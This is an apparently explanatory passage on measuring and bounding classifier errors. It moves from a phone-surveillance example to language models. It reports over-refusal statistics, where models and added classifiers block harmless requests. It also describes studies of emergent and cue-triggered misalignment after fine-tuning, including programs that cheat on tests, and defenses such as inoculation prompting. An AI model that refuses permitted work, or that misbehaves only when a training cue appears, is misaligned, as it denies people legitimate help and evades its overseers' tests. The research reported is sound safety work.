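The phone investigator has a list of 2,000 accepted users and cannot tell that 1,200 of them are neighbors. By counting, sampling and choosing test cases well, the investigator can estimate how many users were accepted by mistake and find out who they are. A fine-tuned language model produces no list, so developers test its behavior on other subjects or look for changes in its internal activations.

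### Estimating precision without outsiders

The earlier formula for precision used the false positive rate, which takes labeled non-members to measure. An equivalent formula avoids it. Members make up a share π of the population and the classifier accepts a share r of them, so accepted members are πr of all users. If the classifier accepts a share A of all users, then

precision = πr / A.

The investigator can measure A directly and estimate r from known members held back from training. On the phone network, the formula gives a precision of 0.01 × 0.8 / 0.02 = 40%, which is correct. Estimating r from a sample adds a little uncertainty. If the classifier accepts 160 of 200 held-out members, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 74% to 85%, which puts precision between roughly 37% and 43%.

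Wrong assumptions matter much more. In every row of the table below, the investigator sees the same figures: 160 of 200 known members accepted, and 2,000 names on the list. An investigator who assumes that the group has 1,000 members, and that the known ones are typical, will calculate each time that 40% of the names on the list are members.

| Size of the group | Undiscovered members accepted | Members on the list | True precision |
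|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 40% |
| 500 | 80% | 400 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 560 | 28% |
| 500 | 50% | 310 | 15.5% |

The second row uses the wrong class prior. Positive and unlabeled data give only an upper limit on the prior. Here the limit is 2.5%, because a higher prior would imply a precision above 100%.

In the third row, the known members are not typical, because the classifier finds them more easily than the others. *Identifying Labeling Mechanism in Positive–Unlabeled Learning under Unknown Class Prior* proposes a test for this problem that doesn't need the class prior. The test selects unlabeled items that are very likely to be members, limiting the share of mistakes among them, and then checks whether the labeled members look like a random sample of the resulting set. But it can hardly detect members of a kind that has no labels, such as the town members in the checkpoint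 example, because nothing in the data marks them as likely members.

The investigator can compare the precision of two classifiers without knowing π, because π cancels out of the ratio of their precisions. Suppose a second classifier accepts 70% of the held-out members and 1,000 users overall. Its recall divided by its acceptance rate is 0.7 / 0.01 = 70, and the first classifier's is 0.8 / 0.02 = 40. The second classifier is therefore 1.75 times as precise, whether the two precisions are 70% and 40% or 35% and 20%. This comparison still assumes that the known members are typical.

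### PU methods tested with labels their users would lack

Researchers who develop PU methods usually start from a fully labeled data set and hide most of the labels, so that they can score the finished classifier against the hidden labels. In *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, Saunders and Freitas (2022) reviewed 51 articles that proposed such methods and pointed out that many standard measures cannot be calculated exactly without full labels.

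Hidden labels cause a problem if they also influence training, for example through the validation set that developers use to choose settings such as how long to train. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that many PU methods rely on a validation set that contains labeled non-members. Real users have no labeled non-members, and if they did, they could train on them directly.

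Wang and colleagues compared 17 methods and chose the settings in three ways. One used the true labels. Another used "proxy accuracy", which needs only positives, unlabeled items and the class prior:

proxy accuracy = 2πr + (1 − A).

This is the earlier error formula rearranged. It always equals the true accuracy plus π, so it ranks classifiers correctly. The remaining option was a proxy for AUC that treats every unlabeled item as a non-member and doesn't need the prior.

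On one image task, selecting models by proxy accuracy instead of the true labels lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points for 16 of the 17 methods. The exception, Holistic-PU, fell from 81.8% to 50.2%. Half of the test images were members, and its F₁ of 66.6% is almost exactly what a classifier would score by accepting every image. A user without labeled non-members would have selected a model whose boundary took in the whole population.

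The AUC proxy could fail in the same way, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. When Wang and colleagues used this proxy to choose settings for the P3MIX-E method, the resulting classifier ranked images very well, with an AUC of 0.93, but accepted all of them. They recommend choosing the proxy that matches the measure the user cares about.

They also found that many comparisons mishandle the unlabeled data. Some methods require the unlabeled items to be a random sample of the whole population, but researchers often test them on a population from which the labeled members are missing. Putting those members back raised the accuracy of one early method from 80.2% to 85.9%. The same mistake would inflate the precision estimate. The classifier accepts 1,840 of the 99,800 unlabeled phone users, and using that rate for A would give a precision of 43% instead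 of 40%.

*PU-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 18 methods and 8 data sets in 2,880 evaluations, and it tests how well the methods withstand biased labels and low label frequencies. According to Papernotes' machine-written summary of the study, every method did worse when the labels were biased. Also according to the summary, the study treated the class prior as known and chose among trained versions by their F₁ on a validation set, averaged over both classes. If that validation set had true labels, the results apply to users who know more than the phone investigator does.

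### Auditing the accepted items

The most direct way to estimate how many accepted users do not belong is to investigate a random sample of them. Suppose an improved classifier produces a new list, and investigators check 300 names picked at random. If 270 are members, the estimated precision is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 93%. This estimate doesn't require knowing the class prior or assuming that the known members are typical, and the interval is about the same for a list of 5,000 names as for one of 5 million. The reported check of Lavender's selections was an audit of this kind. The investigators need evidence of membership besides the features the classifier used, or they will repeat its mistakes.

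The result applies only to the audited threshold and population. As the Lavender example showed, lowering the threshold can reduce precision. A change in population can also reduce it, even if the classifier accepts the same share of each kind of user. On a network with the same 1,000 members but twice as many neighbors, the original classifier would accept 2,400 neighbors along with its 800 members, and precision would fall from 40% to 25%.

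An audit can show that the formula's precision estimate is wrong without showing why. Suppose investigators audit the original list and find a precision of 28% instead of 40%. The group may have only 700 members, or it may have 1,000 and the classifier may miss more of the undiscovered ones than the formula assumes. To tell which, the investigators would have to look for missed members among the 98,000 rejected users. A random sample of 300 would contain an average of 0.4 missed members in the first case and 1.3 in the second, which is too small a difference to be useful.

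Random sampling also provides little information about particular groups of neighbors. Suppose the 2,000 neighbors consist of 500 relatives and 1,500 drivers, and the classifier accepts 450 of the relatives and 750 of the drivers. The false positive rate is 90% for relatives and 50% for drivers. But a random sample of 300 users from the whole network would contain only about six neighbors, one or two of them relatives.

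A **stratified** audit samples each group separately. If the investigators check 100 relatives and 100 drivers, they will find that the classifier accepts about 90 and 50 of them. Weighting each rate by the size of its group gives the overall figure:

(500 × 0.9 + 1,500 × 0.5) / 99,000 = 1.2%,

provided the classifier accepts none of the 97,000 dissimilar users, which a third sample can check. The stratified audit costs no more per person than a random one, and it shows that a relative of a member is very likely to end up on the list. It does require the investigators to know which groups to sample. If couriers for a local restaurant also call like members and nobody has thought of them, they remain hidden in the large third group.

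### Near misses and over-refusal

A **contrast set** tests the boundary with pairs of items, each pairing a member of the target concept with a near miss. The two items differ only in what decides membership, so a learner that relies on surface features will treat them the same way.

Developers of language models use such tests to measure how far a model's refusals spread. The target concept here is harmful requests, and its neighbors are harmless requests that resemble them. For example, a test might pair a question about how to kill a frozen computer program with one about how to kill a person. Refusing the harmless request is a false positive, called **over-refusal**. XSTest, a widely used test, contains matched safe and unsafe prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs prompts on the same subject, so that a model cannot tell them apart by subject alone.

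Testing only on harmless prompts can be misleading, because a model that never refuses would get a perfect score. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both over-refusal and unsafe answers in 21 open-weight models. On OR-Bench, a set of borderline prompts, over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. DeepSeek-R1-7B had the lowest rate but gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the harmful prompts. Airavata had the highest rate and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7%. Across the 21 models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated. Qwen-2.5-7B kept both below 1%, so a model can avoid one error without making the other.

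The rates for newer commercial models depend heavily on the test. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent the harmless prompts from several tests to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. Two other language models judged each reply, and a reply counted as a refusal only if both agreed. The table also gives separate figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, because a classifier outside the model often blocked a prompt before the model had finished, or even begun, its answer.

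| Test | Harmless prompts | Refused, range for six models | Refused by Opus 5 | Blocked before Opus 5 could answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% to 2.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% to 32.8% | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% to 45.2% | 15.7% | 13.0% |

The same models refuse far more often on the newer tests, which contain harder near misses, than on XSTest, so XSTest alone would make over-refusal look almost solved. The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Over all the prompts in the study, including harmful ones, the two judges found that GPT-5 mini refused 20.9%. A search for typical opening phrases gave 32.8%, because this model often starts with a refusal and then answers anyway.

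Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Jordan's figures support this for refusals the model writes itself. But a user gets no answer in either case, and on OR-Bench-Hard the two figures add up to 23.6%, which moves Opus 5 from the lowest rate of the six to the third highest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar division. The underlying model rarely refuses harmless requests, but the added classifiers still block some harmless or borderline cybersecurity requests as a deliberate safety margin.

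Near-miss tests do not measure how often ordinary users encounter the problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that three open-weight models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 real chatbot prompts. Some of those refusals may have been correct, because the prompts probably still include some harmful requests. The report finds that its own model, Beam, is less willing to answer harmless requests on safety-related subjects, but that this reluctance doesn't extend to ordinary requests. If near misses make up 1% of all requests and a model refuses 30% of them, they add only 0.3 percentage points to its overall refusal rate.

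The near-miss rate is the relevant one for people who mostly ask about a sensitive subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes two companies' tests of Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. One found that the system handed about 8% of a broad set of tasks to an older model. The other saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The companies used different question sets, so they measured different rates.

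Averages can also hide differences between groups. On a test about social groups, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage. Such rates are meaningful only if harmless prompts are counted separately from harmful ones, because a group that appears in more of the hateful prompts will have more refusals for that reason alone.

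Every contrast set has the same weakness as a stratified audit, because it covers only the near misses its designers thought of. Developers can also train on a published test, or on prompts like it, which may raise a model's score without moving the rest of the boundary.

### Testing a fine-tuned model on other subjects

A developer can check a fine-tuned model by asking it and the original model the same questions about subjects outside the training data. The original model's answers serve as the reference, so nobody has to write correct answers in advance. Domingues and colleagues ran a large test of this kind. Li and colleagues found that harm decreases with distance from the training data, which suggests testing the nearest subjects first.

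A test that finds no harmful answers only limits how common they can be. If none of 300 answers is harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate on such questions is below 1%. But if the rate were one in 500, a test of 300 answers would still have a 55% chance of finding no harmful ones, and a popular product may answer millions of questions a day.

The limit also applies only to questions like those in the test and to the behavior the developer measured. The model trained on old bird names might pass a test for harmful advice, because saying that the telegraph is a recent invention isn't harmful. Adding random tokens to the end of a question can change how harmful the answer is, so a model that passes with one wording may fail with another.

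### Screening training data with persona vectors

A developer can look for signs of a side effect before training. A **persona vector** is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait, such as malice or flattery. Researchers find it by comparing answers with and without the trait, as with the misalignment direction described earlier. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites 2025 research by Chen and colleagues on using such representations to control a model's traits during fine-tuning.

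To screen a data set, the developer compares each training answer with the answer that the original model would have given to the same prompt:

score = (h_training − h_own) · v / ‖v‖,

where h_training and h_own are the average activations for the two answers and v is the persona vector. A high score means that the training answer expresses more of the trait than the model's own answer does, so training on it is likely to strengthen the trait. The developer can remove the highest-scoring examples or read them first. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because some prompts evoke a trait whatever the answer is. A question about a murder, for example, may activate the direction for malice even when the reply is harmless.

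Screening works only for traits the developer chose in advance. A vector for malice would not flag old bird names, because they contain nothing malicious. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code are nearly unrelated, which suggests that one vector may be too narrow even for the right trait.

### Comparing activations before and after training

Another method starts from the finished model and doesn't require the training data or a list of traits. *Narrow Finetuning* describes a technique called the Activation Difference Lens. The researchers ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and recorded the activations of a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position j, they calculated the average difference

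δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ).

If fine-tuning had changed the model only on the subject of the fine-tuning data, this difference should contain little information about that subject, because the text was unrelated to it. The researchers interpreted the difference by translating it into the words that the model associates with it, and by adding a magnified version of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests.

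Both methods often revealed what the model had been trained on. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the associated words included "stocks" and "investments". When the magnified difference was added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences, yet the words associated with the difference included "cat" and "kitty".

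The researchers tested the technique on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could question both models and had to describe the purpose of the training. Compared with agents that could only ask questions, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

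The trace seems to be a form of boundary spread. When the researchers removed it from the activations, the fine-tuned models did worse on their training data and better on unrelated text. They attribute the trace to overfitting, since the examples in a narrow data set all have something in common and the model learns to predict it everywhere.

The technique shows what a model was trained on more reliably than how far the training spread. The agent noticed that the finance model also recommended extreme risks on other subjects, but it may have learned this by questioning the model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, and the researchers could not rule out that other problems remained. A faint trace is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on a broad mixture is safe. The technique also requires the weights of both models, which outsiders rarely have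 for commercial systems.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, look for individual inputs that differ from what a model has learned to process. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into separate concepts. Unusual inputs tend to activate more concepts. In a small model trained on cleanly spelled children's stories, putting a typing error in every word activated nearly 30% more concepts. The signal needs no labels, and it also flagged jailbreak prompts that had produced unsafe answers. But neighbors look familiar, so the signal is likely to miss them. On the phone network, a detector of this kind might flag a user with a very strange calling pattern but would probably miss a member's brother who calls the same people at the same hours.

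## How can the spread be bounded?

The methods in the last section estimate how far a boundary has already spread. A bound would limit the errors in advance, for example by ensuring that at most one in ten people on a list are outsiders. Statisticians have proved several such bounds for classifiers, but each limits a particular error and needs a particular kind of data. Fine-tuned language models have no comparable guarantee, and developers rely on training methods that reduced the spread in tests.

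### What 99 held-out members guarantee

**Conformal calibration** converts a classifier's scores into accept-or-reject decisions with a known error rate, however the classifier works. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version that needs only members. The phone investigator could train a classifier on 101 of the 200 known members, hold out the other 99, and proceed as follows:

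1. Score the 99 held-out members, with higher scores for people who look more like members.
2. Score a new user, and count how many of the 99 have the same score or a lower one.
3. Calculate p = (1 + count) / (99 + 1).
4. Reject the user if p is 0.05 or less, which happens when at most four of the 99 score that low.

If the new user is a member drawn in the same way as the 99, and there are no ties, they are equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The rule rejects only users in the lowest five places, so it rejects a member with probability 5/100.

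This argument never mentions non-members. The table shows what the rule would accept on average with three different classifiers.

| Classifier | Members accepted | Neighbors accepted | Other users accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores members above everyone else | 950 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Scores neighbors like members | 950 | 1,900 | 0 | 33% |
| Gives everyone a random score | 950 | 1,900 | 92,150 | 1% |

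The guarantee holds in all three rows. Its terms can mislead because Bates and colleagues are looking for outliers. In their paper, a false positive is a member whom the system reports as an outsider, and the false discovery rate is the share of members among the people it reports. Both terms concern members wrongly reported as outsiders, so a limit on either does not limit boundary spread, in which outsiders are accepted as members.

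The main assumption is that the held-out members are typical of the members the classifier will be used on. If police found all 99 at checkpoints on one road, the rule could reject every member in town.

The 5% is also an average over possible sets of 99. For about one set in twenty, the threshold rejects more than 9% of members. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for nearly all sets, but the adjusted rule rejects fewer people, including outsiders.

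The rule becomes cruder with fewer held-out members. According to *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025), the chance of rejecting a member at level β lies between ⌊β(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1) and β, where n is the number held out and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At the 5% level, the lower bound is zero for any n below 19, and the rule then accepts everyone. The NSA had seven couriers, so even if it had held out all of them, the smallest possible p-value would have been 1/8, above the 5% level.

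Outsiders among the positive examples also loosen the boundary. If five of the 99 were outsiders who scored below every member, the investigator would accept everyone who scored at least as high as the best of those five. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proposes removing likely outsiders from the held-out set before calculating the p-values.

### What unlabeled data add

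An unlabeled sample gives the investigator a simple limit on the false positive rate. Let A be the share of the population that the classifier accepts, π the class prior, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Accepted users are either members or non-members, so

A = πr + (1 − π)f.

Since πr cannot be negative, (1 − π)f is at most A, and therefore

f ≤ A / (1 − π).

The classifier in the running example accepts 2% of users, so its false positive rate is at most 0.02 / 0.99, or 2.02%. The true rate is 1.2%. The bound requires a random sample from the population where the developer will use the classifier, and an upper limit on the class prior. It does not require typical positives or a correct hypothesis class. For a rare group, a rough limit on the prior is enough. If the investigator knew only that members make up at most 2.5% of users, the bound would rise to 2.05%.

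The bound is easy to meet because the number of people wrongly accepted can't exceed the number accepted. It would hold even if all 2,000 people on the list were outsiders, so it limits the false positive rate but not precision. In practice, an investigator can cap the false positive rate by limiting how many users they accept. Accepting only the 500 highest-scoring users keeps the rate at or below 0.51%, whatever the classifier has learned.

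The earlier formula for wrongly accepted users gives the exact rate, f = (A − πr) / (1 − π). Using it to get a tighter bound requires a lower limit on recall, which depends on the positives being typical, and a lower limit on the class prior instead of an upper one.

### Limiting the share of outsiders on a list

To control precision directly, the investigator has to compare each user with people known not to belong. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) includes a method that does this. With n₀ labeled non-members, each user gets

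p = (1 + number of labeled non-members who score at least as high) / (n₀ + 1).

A small p means that few outsiders look this much like a member. The investigator sorts the m users by p-value, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, where q is the tolerated share of outsiders, and lists the k users with the smallest p-values. This is the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. At most about mt outsiders should have p-values below a limit t by chance. Here t is qk/m, so at most about qk of the k people listed should be outsiders.

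Under the method's assumptions, the expected share of outsiders on the list is at most q. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) warns that the procedure may find few of the people sought. This can happen when the group is rare. If an investigator screens all 100,000 users, tolerates 10% outsiders and hopes to list 1,000 people, those people must have p-values of at most 0.1 × 1,000 / 100,000 = 0.001. That requires at least 999 labeled non-members, all of whom score below everyone on the list.

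About 20 of 999 randomly chosen non-members would be neighbors. If neighbors score like members, some of those 20 will outscore most members, and the procedure will almost always return an empty list. An empty list is correct here because two thirds of any list of similar callers would be non-members.

The guarantee assumes that the labeled non-members are a random sample of all non-members. If the investigator had drawn all 999 from the dissimilar users, all 3,000 similar callers would have a p-value of 0.001, and the procedure would accept them despite its nominal 10% limit on outsiders.

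### Leaving the doubtful cases to people

A classifier can also abstain, giving no verdict on some items and passing them to a person. In *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020) learn a separate region for each class. Each region is as large as possible while containing few items from other classes, and the system abstains on whatever falls between the regions. They point out that this approach is nearly the opposite of anomaly detection, which looks for the smallest region that misses few members.

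In one of their examples, items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an item at position x is a member with probability x. A classifier that must always answer is wrong at least 25% of the time. If it may abstain, and its errors must not exceed a share ε of all items, it can answer for at most a share 2√ε of them. To reduce its errors to 1%, it can therefore answer for only 20% of items and must send the other 80% to a person.

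Gangrade and colleagues limit errors as a share of all items, which is too lenient for a rare group. On the phone network, a 1% limit would permit 1,000 mistakes, which is also the number of members. The investigator should instead limit the errors among accepted users. Gangrade and colleagues' method also needs labeled examples of every class, drawn from the population where the developer will use it. Its error limit covers only the classifier's decisions, so a review as quick as the one reported for Lavender may only move errors from the classifier to the reviewers.

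### Choosing which people to investigate

All these methods work better with more labels, so an investigator with a small budget has to choose carefully whom to investigate. Mansouri and colleagues analyze the hardest version of this problem, in which an investigation can confirm a member but can never clear anyone. Investigating a member confirms their membership with probability ω. Otherwise the result is blank, as it always is for a non-member.

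If the investigator knows the class prior π, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Discard every hypothesis that accepts noticeably more than a share π of an unlabeled sample.
2. Draw users at random, and investigate only those on whom the remaining hypotheses disagree.
3. After each confirmed member, discard the hypotheses that reject that person.
4. Stop when the remaining hypotheses disagree about at most a share ε of users, and return any of them.

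Blank results never rule out a boundary that is too wide, so the first step has to rule it out. By the earlier counting argument, the remaining hypotheses wrongly accept at most about as many people as they miss, and the confirmed members limit how many they miss.

The first step also ensures that at least a share ω/(4θ) of the investigations confirm a member, because at least a share 1/(4θ) of the disputed users are members. Here θ is the **disagreement coefficient**, which measures how many users are in dispute among hypotheses that differ only slightly. It is 2 for a cutoff on one measurement but can be far larger for other classes.

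The number of investigations needed is at most proportional to

θ² · ln(1/ε) · [d ln θ + ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ω,

where d is the VC dimension and δ the tolerated chance of failure. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% multiplies this by roughly 1.5. With randomly chosen examples, the requirement would grow about tenfold.

If π is unknown, the algorithm starts with a high upper limit on it and tracks how often investigations confirm someone. When confirmations are too rare, it treats the limit as too high and lowers it halfway toward the share of users whom all the remaining hypotheses accept. These guarantees assume that one hypothesis is exactly right, that every member is equally easy to confirm, and that no single combination of features is shared by a measurable fraction of the population. Neighbors who look identical to members would violate the first assumption.

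When investigations can also clear people, the most useful labels are those of near misses. If the investigator checked 100 random users, about two would be neighbors, compared with about 65 if the investigator checked 100 unlabeled users that the classifier had accepted. Adding those 65 to the training data as non-members would give the classifier negative examples exactly where it had spread. But people chosen this way don't represent the population, so the investigator needs a separate random sample for calibration or auditing.

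### Training a safety classifier on harmless lookalikes

Developers of safety classifiers can write near misses instead of searching for them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes two open-weight classifiers that screen requests before they reach a language model. The developers divided their safety rules into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful one, they generated harmless counterparts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose, such as journalism, teaching or defense. They also wrote harmful and harmless prompts in 46 languages, so that the classifiers would not treat an unfamiliar language as a sign of danger.

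Averaged over seven test sets, the false positive rate is 4.3% for the smaller model and 3.5% for the larger one. The smaller model misses 9.5% of harmful prompts. The difference between the two false positive rates reflects model size. Measuring how much the harmless counterparts helped would require a comparison with the same classifier trained without them. False positives also matter more when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful and the smaller model's rates held, more than four in five of the prompts it flagged would be harmless.

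*Safety for Whom?* describes training data for language models that includes 18 types of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech, satire and historical discussion. The researchers removed any prompt for which the target model did not produce a verified helpful answer. This protects the quality of the examples, but it may exclude the prompts that the model refuses most persistently.

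Near-miss training gives no general bound on the spread. It should correct the boundary around the kinds of lookalikes in the training data, but other kinds may remain on the wrong side.

### Defenses during fine-tuning

A company that lets customers fine-tune its language models faces a similar problem, since it cannot write near misses for every customer's data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defenses that such a company could apply to any fine-tuning job. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of harmful examples: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The defenses were:

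- **KL penalty**: training adds a cost when the model's predictions differ from the original model's.
- **Feature-distance penalty**: training adds a cost when the model's internal activations move away from the original ones.
- **Preventive steering**: during training, the developers add a persona vector for malice to the activations. The weights then have less reason to move in that direction, and the developers remove the vector afterward.
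- **Interleaved ordinary data**: the developers mix in ordinary requests with good answers, equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data.
- **Inoculation prompting**: every training example carries an instruction to be malicious, which the developers drop after training. (A later part of this section explains why this can help.)

For one version of interleaving, the researchers chose ordinary examples whose answers were much less likely under models they had trained to be misaligned than under the original model. They left out refusals, which had led to more incoherent answers.

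The table averages the results over the four harmful sets. "Narrow behavior" is how often the model gave harmful answers on the subject it was trained on, a proxy here for its ability to learn from the customer's data. The last three columns give accuracy on harmless tasks: arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, questions in Faroese, and school mathematics learned by reinforcement learning.

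| Defense | Broad misbehavior | Narrow behavior | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34% | 42% | 91% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 45% | 88% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 34% | 39% | not reported |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35% | 49% | 38% |
| Interleaved data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 34% | 41% | 91% |
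| Interleaved data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36% | 40% | not reported |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 36% | 43% | 91% |

The feature-distance penalty had no effect. The KL penalty and preventive steering nearly eliminated the broad misbehavior but also interfered with learning. Steering was harmless in ordinary fine-tuning on benign tasks, but in reinforcement learning accuracy fell below the 66% that the model had before training. Selected ordinary data had the best overall results.

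That advantage shrank on a model with 32 billion parameters. Broad misbehavior averaged 30.3% without a defense, 5.2% with random ordinary data, and 4.5% with either selected data or inoculation prompting. Preventive steering reduced it to 0.6%, but it again reduced the narrow behavior too. Most figures in the study come from single runs, so small differences between defenses mean little.

The KL penalty impeded learning because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuning examples themselves, so it resisted the behavior those examples taught. Soligo and colleagues had applied theirs to prompts outside the chosen subject. Strengthening Kaczér's penalty reduced broad misbehavior but also suppressed the narrow behavior. On medical advice, a weak penalty left broad misbehavior at 10.3% and narrow behavior at 52.5%, while a penalty ten times stronger reduced them to zero and 6.6%.

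A KL penalty still comes closer than the other defenses to giving a mathematical bound. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' answers is K, the probability of any kind of answer differs between them by at most √(K/2). If K is 0.02, fine-tuning can have made any kind of harmful answer at most 10 percentage points more likely.

This limit holds only for the kind of prompts on which the developer measured K, and K must cover whole answers. Training penalties usually average the divergence over tokens, but the divergence of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens. At 0.02 per token, a 100-token answer has a divergence of 2, which raises the limit to 100 percentage points and so rules nothing out.

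### Naming the unwanted trait during training

Two teams introduced **inoculation prompting** in 2025. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then leaves that instruction out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the finished model answered in English, often in capitals.

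A single instruction naming malice almost eliminated the broad misbehavior on three data sets that cause emergent misalignment, while the models still learned the narrow behavior. One of the three sets contained only unpopular tastes in art and music, which are harmless.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. If the original model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 1%, the loss on that example is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If the instruction raises the probability to 50%, the loss starts at about 0.7, and much less remains to be learned.

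In an independent paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report results that mostly support this account. They tested the method on programs that cheat on tests, misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, flattery and toxic replies. In four of five cases, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training also suppressed it better afterward, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case used a model without instruction training. No instruction drew out any cheating beforehand, yet inoculation still reduced it, so the explanation seems incomplete. The method was also sensitive to wording, since changing one verb in an instruction made it much less effective against flattery.

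### Misbehavior tied to a cue

A model trained in this way has seen the unwanted behavior only alongside the instruction. Its examples therefore fit the rule "misbehave in contexts like this one" as well as they fit the rule "behave well whenever the instruction is absent". Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models often learn a rule like the first, and that inoculation prompting is not the only cause. They asked fine-tuned models the standard test questions, then repeated the questions with harmless cues that resembled the training data in subject, format or wording.

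| Treatment of the insecure-code examples | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed with ordinary chat (20% insecure code) | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixed with ordinary chat (20% insecure code) | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Followed by 10,000 ordinary examples | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.4% |
| Presented as material for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

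Diluting the insecure code further did little to weaken the effect. With a cue, GPT-4o's misbehavior rate was 25.0% when 90% of the data was insecure code, only slightly higher than when 20% was. Ordinary examples function like labeled non-members, and here they seem to have taught the model when to misbehave rather than to stop misbehaving. With a cue, the models still gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code.

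The last row revises the earlier finding that the classroom examples avoid emergent misalignment. They did cause some, though at a far lower rate than unexplained insecure code. In GPT-4o, the same data produced almost none.

After inoculation prompting, the instruction used in training was a strong cue. In some experiments, instructions that shared only a few words with it or had the opposite meaning were strong cues too. The effect was weaker when the model trained on answers it had written itself (11.6%, compared with 21.6% for answers from another model). Including written reasoning in the training data also weakened it, and in one model the rate with the original instruction fell from 18.4% to 3.1%.

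These two findings may partly explain why inoculation has worked well in practice. Dubiński and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic researchers that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the company's reinforcement learning, where models train on their own answers and reasoning. But the company's tests did not include the training instruction, so they may have missed some of the remaining misalignment.

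All three treatments still reduced the overall rate of misbehavior, so the findings are not a reason to abandon them. Dubiński and colleagues note that the best defense in the earlier comparison, selected ordinary data, is a form of mixing, so the findings do change how to read that comparison. They did not test KL penalties or preventive steering, so how those perform when a cue is present remains an open question.

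### Replacing the instruction with an adapter

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, respond by inoculating without an instruction. The developer first trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model, to display only the unwanted trait, using unrelated data, and freezes it. A second adapter then learns the actual task while the first is attached. The developer then discards the first adapter and keeps the second. Because no instruction accompanies the training data, the misbehavior has no particular wording to become tied to.

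Across nine tests on several model families, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly and produced fewer and weaker cue effects than inoculation prompting. It also worked for traits that an instruction could not draw out, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it. Two variants preserved more of the wanted behavior but suppressed the unwanted trait less and allowed more cue effects. The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The method also requires the developer to know the unwanted trait and have examples of it.

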